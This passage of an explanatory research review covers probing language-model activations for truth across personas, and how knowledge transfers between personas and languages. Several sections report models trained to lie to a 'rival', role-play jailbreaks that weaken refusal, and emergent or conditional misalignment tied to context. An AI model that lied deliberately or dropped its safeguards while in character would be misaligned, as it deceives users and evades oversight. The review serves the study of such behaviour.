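Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, b is the constant and s is the score. To train a probe for truth, researchers run the network on statements labelled true or false. They leave the network unchanged and adjust the probe's weights until true statements score high and false ones score low.

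Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two activations, the probe's weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0. If "Paris is in France" produces activations of 3 and 1, its score is 6 − 1 = 5. If "Paris is in Japan" produces 1 and 4, its score is 2 − 4 = −2.

Researchers then test the probe on new statements. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one, so the probe separates them perfectly but in reverse.

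A probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers train a probe on randomly labelled words. If the probe learns the random labels almost as easily as the real ones, a high score on the real labels is weak evidence about what the network represents.

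### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on a truthful persona still identifies the correct answer when an untruthful persona is responding. They trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, for 96 models in total. Each learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did.

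Bob's mistakes follow rules. When checking addition, he accepts a total whose first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 34 + 25 = 69. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it lies east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north. Unlike the personas in the previous two sections, Bob gives wrong answers rather than denying that he knows the right ones.

The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and then applied them to prompts with Bob. They measured success as

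R = (a − f) / (c − f)

where a is the probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts. The floor, f, is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling, c, is that of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. R is therefore 0 if the probe does no better than Bob's answers, and 1 if it finds the truth as well as it could with Alice.

The best of seven methods recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method's AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so

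R = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.76

or 75% before rounding. This test is closer to a real audit, in which people can check only the easier answers.

The results behind the averages varied by topic and layer. The models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes about capital cities and authors, so the floor and ceiling for those topics were too close together for R to mean much. Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those in later layers sometimes switched to tracking what the model was about to output.

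### Three hypotheses about a persona's knowledge

Before running the experiment, Mallen and colleagues set out three ways a network might store what Alice and Bob know. It might represent each persona's knowledge only when that persona is present, or it might represent both personas' knowledge all the time. The third possibility, which they called the "Chameleon" hypothesis, is that the network has one central representation, probably of the truth, and adjusts its output to fit the role.

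The hypotheses lead to different predictions for a probe that moves from one persona to the other:

| Where the knowledge is | Trained with Alice, tested with Bob | Trained with Bob, tested with Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Only with its own persona | Bob's answers, or nothing | Alice's answers, or nothing |
| Present with every persona | Correct answers | Bob's answers |
| One central representation of truth | Correct answers | No clear sign of Bob's answers |

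The 89% result is evidence against the idea that knowledge disappears with its persona, but it fits the other two hypotheses equally well. Probes trained on Bob's answers help distinguish between those two. When the researchers applied these probes to Alice's prompts, the probes' predictions did not follow the model's output, which was correct. This suggests that Bob's answers were also present while the model answered as Alice, and Mallen and colleagues concluded that some of the models' knowledge did not depend on the persona.

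This is the best reading of the middle layers, but activity in the later layers looks more like the network adjusting its answer to the role. The experiment may also have favoured this result, because the researchers trained both personas into the same network on the same questions. Learning two answers to every question encourages a network to keep both available, but a character that a user invents in one sentence might not have the same effect.

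### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Alice always gives the correct answer, so a probe trained on her prompts could learn to detect either the truth or whatever the model is about to say. Mallen and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity, and Jayabahu (2026) showed in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that it can be badly misleading.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. Its final-layer activations still contained the secret value when the rival asked, since a probe trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival had an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations, so an auditor using only that probe might wrongly conclude that the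 model had hidden or lost the truth.

In the final layer, the probe trained on the ally tracked the expected answer. That answer is always the opposite of the truth when a rival asks, so the probe's output was almost perfectly reversed. In earlier layers, the same kind of probe tracked the truth, as Mallen's probes had.

The comparison was not quite even, because the better probe had about twice as many training examples. It also needed labelled lies, which an auditor may not have. And since the prompt stated the secret value, the probe may only have detected the value copied from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a version where the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The value became readable only in deeper layers, which suggests that the network had computed it, but the model only sometimes lied to the rival in this version.

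A similar ambiguity affects models that lie on instruction. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to judge statements incorrectly, and its accuracy on simple ones fell from 97% to 10%. Probes could predict the model's answers under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. They inferred that the model retains the facts and that later layers switch the answer. This is plausible, but they trained the probes to predict the model's answers rather than whether the statements were true, and they acknowledge that probes cannot prove where the switch happens.

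Activations may also encode whether the current persona is truthful, rather than the truth itself or the next answer. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a network learns to separate truth from falsehood by grouping sources that tend to be reliable. In their account, the network represents a truthful persona and infers from context whether that persona is speaking. They found that training a model on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. A probe given only the activations for the question could also predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful.

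If they are right, a truth probe may partly measure what a reliable speaker would say. That usually matches the truth, but the two could differ on a question that reliable sources get wrong.

### Truth while a model plays a role

Alice and Bob are little more than names. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used fuller characters, including ten historical figures such as Darwin. They collected false claims that each character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible ether. On their scale, 0 is the average probe score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

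When a prompt or a set of biographical facts put the model in character, it spoke as the character would, but the probe scores changed little. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second was a longer process in which the model learned a character's outlook and described itself in that role. The third used harmful medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow type of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

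| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable because it covers different claims, and the shift it reports is for claims about historical atrocities, which changed the most. Still, the difference between the two kinds of character training is large. A model with the lighter training will say that the ether exists but usually withdraws the claim when someone asks whether it is sure, often without leaving the role. After the longer training, the model mostly stands by the claim. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Deep enough training may therefore change what the network treats as true,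 not just what the character says.

These scores don't clearly measure belief. After the lighter training, the characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 on the scale, only 0.05 higher than before training. The starting score was probably this high because an old scientific theory sounds more plausible than an ordinary falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

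A long conversation can have a much stronger effect than a short prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. They then read the model's activations as it processed "yes" or "no" after various questions.

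For general science questions, the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones, and the model answered 95% correctly. For questions about chakras, the probe's readings reversed, so wrong answers looked factual. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero.

The readings also flipped each time the speaker changed in a scripted argument between two copies of a model over whether they were conscious. A science-fiction story presented as the model's own writing for the user had far less effect. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to the role the model is playing, not to a change in its underlying knowledge. The speed of the flips supports this explanation, since a network that had lost a fact could not recover it as soon as the other speaker began.

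Jayabahu's work suggests another interpretation of the reversal, that the probe may have learned to detect which answer was expected. Lampinen and colleagues had tried to prevent this by including training examples in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model answers everything wrongly, but the readings still reversed. Training a probe on both truthful and untruthful answers is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will work in a new situation.

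It is not clear why truth probes held up better in Sturgeon's experiments. Lampinen found reversals only on the subject of a long conversation, while Sturgeon mostly set up characters with a short description. The two teams also used different models and different kinds of question, and any of these differences could be responsible.

### What seven personas prefer

Unlike facts, preferences differ between personas. A model might represent each persona's preferences separately, or it might use the same representations for all of them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* with seven personas, including the default Assistant and an evil character.

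Researchers repeatedly offered a model two tasks and recorded which one it chose. From these choices, they calculated how strongly each persona preferred each task. They then trained a probe to predict the Assistant's preferences from the model's activations.

The evil persona is the most revealing case because its preferences were slightly opposed to the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its readings should have had a similar correlation with the evil persona's preferences. The actual correlation was +0.24, which is positive but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation. In all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

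The researchers then changed the activations in Gemma-3-27B, adding the probe's direction at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. Averaged over six personas, the model's chance of choosing a given task was about 5% when they subtracted the direction at that task's words and about 95% when they added it. So the direction that the probe had learned from the Assistant also affected the choices of other characters.

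In Mallen's experiment, the correct answer to a sum could still be read from the model's activations when Bob was wrong, whereas the preference probe tracked the preferences of whichever persona was active. The personas seem to represent preferences in the same way, even though their preferences differ. A probe that works on two personas therefore doesn't by itself show that one can access what the other knows or wants.

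The sharing also has limits. A probe did better on the persona it was trained on than on others. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, probes did not transfer at all between that persona and the Assistant. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas.

### Characters that claim to have no rules

Some users try to jailbreak a model, or get around its safety training, by asking it to play a character that claims to have no rules. If the model complies in character with a request it would otherwise refuse, the network may have stopped representing the request as harmful, or it may still represent the harm and comply anyway.

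*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models have one direction in their activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the judgment of harm. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work in which models playing a role acknowledged the risk in their reasoning and complied anyway.

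However, *HARC* (2026) found that other jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal. A character's compliance, even with its claim to have no rules, is therefore poor evidence about what the network represents. Where the signal remains, the network resembles the models in Mallen's experiment, because the relevant information is present but the output doesn't follow it.

### Information that is present but unused

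A probe can find information that plays no part in the persona's answer. Bob's rule for sums probably requires the network to work out the correct total before changing its first digit, while his rule for hemispheres requires only the city's longitude, not its latitude. The best probing method recovered about the same share of the gap for both, 92% for sums and 91% for hemispheres, so the probe's success alone doesn't show which answers depended on the truth.

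Causal tests check whether a network uses the information a probe finds, by changing the activations and letting the network continue. If researchers remove the direction that a probe has found and the answers stay the same, the network was probably not relying on it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which removing some readable features had no effect on behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a model that counts objects in images and found that replacing some middle-layer activations changed the count, even though probes could read little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

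Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a truth probe detects also affect the answers of a model instructed to answer falsely. They broke the activations down into thousands of smaller features and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how much the model's answer depended on them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing 54 of these shared features changed 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%.

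The shared features clearly influenced the model's answers, but removing them did not make the answers more truthful or uncover an honest answer beneath a dishonest one. In one run with fewer features removed, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and only 4 switched the other way, regardless of the facts.

The probe that reads the truth most accurately can be less effective than others at changing behaviour. When Jayabahu pushed the lying model's activations along the direction that had revealed the secret value perfectly, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. Mallen and colleagues also found relatively small effects in the middle layers, where their probes had worked best. They suggest that errors may have built up as the altered activations passed through the remaining layers. A failed intervention may therefore mean either that the model didn't use the information or that the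 intervention disrupted the network. Successful interventions also need careful interpretation, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push had opposite effects before and after the conversation about chakras.

Brain measures have a similar limit. A brain response to another identity's words does not show whether the patient used that memory in deciding what to say. The delay in the concealed information test is closer to a causal test because it is itself an effect on behaviour, but neither measure shows that the patient or the persona could have reported the fact.

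Researchers can run the same model on the same question with a feature present and then with it removed, changing nothing else. They can't do this with a patient, for example by removing her memory of her primary school's name for a single trial to see whether she still hesitates at the word.

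## When knowledge really does not cross within one model

All the personas of a language model share its weights, but what the network learns through one persona is not necessarily usable by the others. A network can be trained on a fact in Arabic hundreds of times and become almost no better at answering questions about it in English. It can also complete a sentence in an encyclopedia article correctly and then fail a question about the same fact. In such cases, a persona's "I don't know" may accurately describe what the network can do at that moment, even though the information is somewhere in the weights.

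### Invented facts in two languages

To test whether a fact crosses from one language to another, researchers must know that the model did not read it in both, which nobody can check in text gathered from the web. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, therefore invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They had a language model write hundreds of short texts about each fact, including blog posts and advertisements, and mixed these into the text they used to train new models from scratch. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. The models then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether Arqous comes from celery, carrot, parsley or spinach stalks. Facts that appeared in neither language served as the never-taught control.

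The measure compares the value of reading a fact in the other language with the value of reading it in the language of the question. Gaber and colleagues fitted the line

accuracy = α + β₁N₁ + β₂N₂

where N₁ is the number of times the fact appeared in the language of the question, N₂ is the number of times it appeared in the other language, and α is the accuracy with no exposure at all. The score is

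100 × β₂ / β₁

A score of 100% means a text in the other language helps as much as one in the question's language, and 0% means it does not help.

In a small model with 360 million weights, 1,000 English texts about a fact raised accuracy on English questions by about 49 percentage points, according to the fitted line, while 1,000 Arabic texts raised it by 0.3 points. The score in this direction is 0.3 / 49, or about 0.6%, and the average over both directions was 0.9%. At that average rate, the model would need more than a hundred texts in one language to improve on questions in the other as much as it would from a single text in that other language.

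| Languages | Size of model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English tokens | 360 million | 12.6% |
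| English and Russian, with Russian words mapped to English tokens | 360 million | 23.3% |

The scores are noisy, and the negative ones mean no measurable transfer. The 95% interval for the smaller model's 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, which includes the larger model's 5.9%. A straight line is also a poor description of learning that is fast at first and then levels off. Gaber and colleagues also tried a curve that allows for this, which fitted the data better and gave 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. They prefer the straight line because its result is easier to interpret. Almost nothing crossed by either method, but the larger model scored higher only with the straight line.

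English and Arabic differ in grammar and script as well as vocabulary, so the researchers isolated vocabulary by training models on two copies of English. Every token in the second copy had a new ID, so at the start of training nothing in the network linked "celery" in one copy to "celery" in the other. Facts did not cross between the copies, although the grammar and meaning were identical. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of the numbers that represent them, the score rose to 82.7%. Sharing a fifth raised it only to 8.6%.

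They then applied this to real languages by replacing each Arabic word with the tokens of an English equivalent, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The score rose to 12.6%, but it was only 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary, so the shared tokens have to mean the same thing in both languages. Separate vocabularies are evidently a large part of the barrier, but they cannot be all of it, because most of the value of the Arabic texts was still lost.

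### The cost of learning everything twice

A few months earlier, Howe and Wingate (2026) had used the same method in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* to measure how much such a barrier hinders learning. They divided ordinary English text between as many as eight separate vocabularies. With eight vocabularies, one model with 42 million weights needed about five times as many training steps to predict text equally well.

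Longer training did not remove the disadvantage. At six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion weights, models with more vocabularies leveled off at worse performance. This suggests the network was learning the same language several times and running out of capacity. A control experiment supports this explanation, since adding a vocabulary took up little capacity unless the model had to learn a language in it. When the second vocabulary contained random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as a model with one vocabulary, but it did worse when the second vocabulary contained English or Russian.

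Howe and Wingate showed by construction that one network can share knowledge across vocabularies with no lasting loss in performance. They trained a model with one vocabulary, copied what it had learned about each token into the other vocabularies, and continued training. After a brief disruption, lasting about 2% of the original number of steps, the model predicted text in all of the vocabularies as well as before. Models also trained at normal speed if matching tokens merely started with identical values. From an ordinary random start, however, training did not produce this sharing.

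Practice at translating between the vocabularies helped surprisingly little. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but when the text was split between two vocabularies, their predictions suffered just as much as without the practice. In the model with about a billion weights, translation practice clearly helped only when there were eight vocabularies and at least half of the training data was translated pairs. A network can therefore convert text from one form to another without using what it learned from the first form to improve its predictions in the second.

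These experiments measured how well models predict text in general, and most of the results come from a single training run per condition. One experiment tested facts, and it is closer to the persona case because both kinds of text could use the same vocabulary. A model with 35 million weights learned details about 15,000 invented people from biographies, from question-and-answer pairs, or from both. After training on biographies alone, it filled in 83.8% of the details in a biography. After training on both formats, it answered nearly all the questions but filled in only 18.8% of the biographical details, or 51.5% when each format had its own vocabulary. The two formats competed for space in the network, although they contained the same facts about the same people in the same language.

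### Facts a model can recite but not use in an answer

Larger models can store more, but they too can fail to produce what they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked four questions without the article.

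GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when they had the article. When they could not reason before answering, they failed to give consistent answers for about a quarter to a third of the facts. The gap looks larger because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either task with the article, but counted as known only if it did well on all four questions. But when the models could reason first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, compared with at most a fifth of the facts they had apparently not stored. For the stored facts they recovered, the problem must have been retrieval.

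The missing facts were often obscure. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

The direction of a question also mattered. A model may correctly name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk) but fail to name the famous band that played its first gig there. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed this with invented people, so they knew whether the name or the description came first in the training text. After training on sentences like "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked for the composer. When the training sentences put the name first, it never answered such questions correctly.

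Berglund and colleagues also checked for a weaker effect, much as psychologists look for implicit memory, but the network gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Yet a model could easily reverse the original sentence if it was in the context. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that reasoning helped somewhat with facts stored in the weights, but that strict reversals remained hard and putting the fact in the context worked best.

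### Separate storage and failed retrieval

Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal problem as a failure of recall, because models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could choose from a list. This resembles a patient who recognises another identity's words but cannot recall them. But the models may have started from a name on the list, such as "Oasis", and checked whether it led to the Boardwalk club, which is the direction they learned. Their success would then show that the network had stored the fact in that direction, but not that it had any link in the other.

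In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internal representations of models trained by methods that do allow them to answer in both directions. The representations were more consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction, than with a single fact that the model could use from either direction.

Capacity use also helps distinguish separate storage from failed retrieval. If the network stored a fact once but failed to retrieve it, adding a second vocabulary should use little extra capacity. Howe and Wingate found that it used a good deal, which points to separate storage. Gaber's results fit this too, because the multiple-choice questions tested recognition, yet reading a fact in Arabic still hardly helped the models answer in English. But the models had no opportunity to reason before choosing. A larger model might translate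 the question into Arabic, find the answer and translate it back, and so answer in English using a fact stored only in Arabic.

When a persona denies knowing a fact, an experimenter has to show both that the fact is in the weights and that the network can produce it without the persona, in the same language and format and in response to the same kind of question.

### The barrier between conversations

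Knowledge also does not carry over from one conversation to the next, for a different reason. If a user tells persona A about feeding ducks, neither A nor persona B will know about it in a new conversation. What the user said is in neither the weights nor the new context, so the network has no memory of it under any persona.

Many assistants now have a memory feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. In the version that *Tailored to you* (2026) describes, a model summarizes each session, including details such as a user's childhood memories of eating fondue, and merges this with the summary of earlier sessions. Any persona that receives the merged summary in a later conversation can use it. If a developer keeps a separate summary for each persona, the personas will seem to have amnesia for each other's conversations, but the barrier will be in the software that controls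 which summary each persona receives.

Removing such a store shows how much a model depends on it. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 0.628 with its memory and 0.417 without it on 300 test items, many of which needed information from earlier sessions. A model can often work out a plausible answer from the question and general knowledge, so the 0.417 need not reflect any memory. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) guarded against this by asking four models 1,000 questions about conversations they had never received, the same precaution as testing people who never heard the story.

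### A model experiment that would match the human one

Neither of the obvious ways to copy the experiments on patients works with a model. If the persona changes from A to B halfway through a conversation, A's story is still in the context, as if the patient held a transcript of it while B answered. If B answers in a new conversation, nothing from A's conversation carries over.

The closest match would put the story into the weights through A alone. An experimenter could invent an event, train the network on many conversations in which only A mentions it, and then question A and B in separate new conversations with no trace of the event in the context. A's answers would show whether the network had stored the event. A copy of the network without this training would be the never-taught control.

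Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained copy gets 25% of multiple-choice questions right, A gets 85% and B gets 70%. B has gained 45 points to A's 60, or 75% of A's improvement, a measure that loosely resembles Gaber's score. Before attributing the shortfall to the change of persona, the experimenter would need to ask A the same questions in a different style. If A's score also fell to 70%, the format would explain the difference. An indirect test, such as whether B's advice depends on the event, could then show whether B uses information that it denies having.

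Even this experiment would differ importantly from the human one. A patient hears a story once and may later remember hearing it, whereas training changes a network gradually over many examples and need not leave a record of any occasion on which A learned the event. Most of a model's knowledge is even less like a patient's memory of the story, because it comes from pre-training, before developers created the assistant. It resembles the general knowledge that patients usually keep when they switch identity. A persona that denies knowing such a fact, even when the fact affects its answers, is therefore a poor parallel to an identity that reports no memory of a story told to another identity.

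### Whether personas resemble languages

Two personas who both speak English use the same tokens with the same meanings. If separate vocabularies are the main barrier between languages, personas should share far more knowledge than English and Arabic do. Some indirect evidence also suggests that networks do not store facts according to who stated them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models trained on documents containing false claims learned them almost as well when the source seemed less credible, though the experiment varied the apparent reliability of the documents rather than the character speaking.

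The experiment with biographies and questions showed, however, that a common vocabulary does not guarantee shared knowledge. Personas can differ much as formats do. If one writes long Victorian letters and another answers in single words, a fact learned in the letters could be harder to produce in the short answers, much as people recall less in an unfamiliar context. If the personas also speak different languages, an experimenter could mistake the language barrier for amnesia between characters.

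The comparison with formats is therefore the better one. If it holds, B should be able to use much of what the network learned as A, but less of it when B's way of speaking is further from the training examples. To test this, researchers would have to train a fact into one persona and check whether another can use it.

### Training one persona and testing another

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains a fact into one persona and tests a different persona on it, though one may exist. Several experiments come close to this design.

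The gender experiment comes closest. In it, a fact learned through the assistant's answers appeared in the user's lines. But Cywiński and colleagues report that the method is highly sensitive to the prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the fact could cross, but a poor measure of how well an ordinary second persona could use it.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to speak as historical figures but kept the character's description in the prompt during testing. They could therefore see whether the character's beliefs had affected the network, but not whether another character had access to those beliefs.

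Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran more than 4,000 training experiments on Gemini 1.5 models. In some, the model learned facts by answering questions in character, for instance as a Yosemite park ranger called Leif. They varied the format of the training data and the tests, and did not set out to compare speakers. Facts about a persona the model should adopt were about as easy to teach as facts about the outside world. The format mattered much more than the kind of fact. Question-and-answer pairs worked far better than encyclopedia-style articles, and a model trained on articles about events in 2024 answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

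In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models read descriptions of several chatbots and could later identify a chatbot from examples of its behaviour. These facts were about personas, but no persona had learned them for another to use.

Other researchers have tried to confine learned behaviour, rather than facts, to one setting. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model on documents saying that AIs may behave badly when a particular invented marker is present and behave well otherwise. They then trained it to give risky advice with the marker in the prompt. Without the marker, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. More of the bad behaviour returned when prompts resembled those used in training, and the method was unreliable in both a smaller and a larger model of the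 same family.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar but unintended dependence on context. After GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching, it seemed well behaved in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt mentioned teaching.

Training can thus tie a habit to a setting, though only loosely. O'Brien and colleagues also found that when the risky advice was in German or Shakespearean prose, the model carried the style into conversations without the marker, although it gave less of the risky advice there. The documents had described only the bad behaviour as belonging to the marked setting. Likewise, a fact might stay with one persona if training presented it as that persona's secret, but be available to the others if that persona had merely been the one to mention it.
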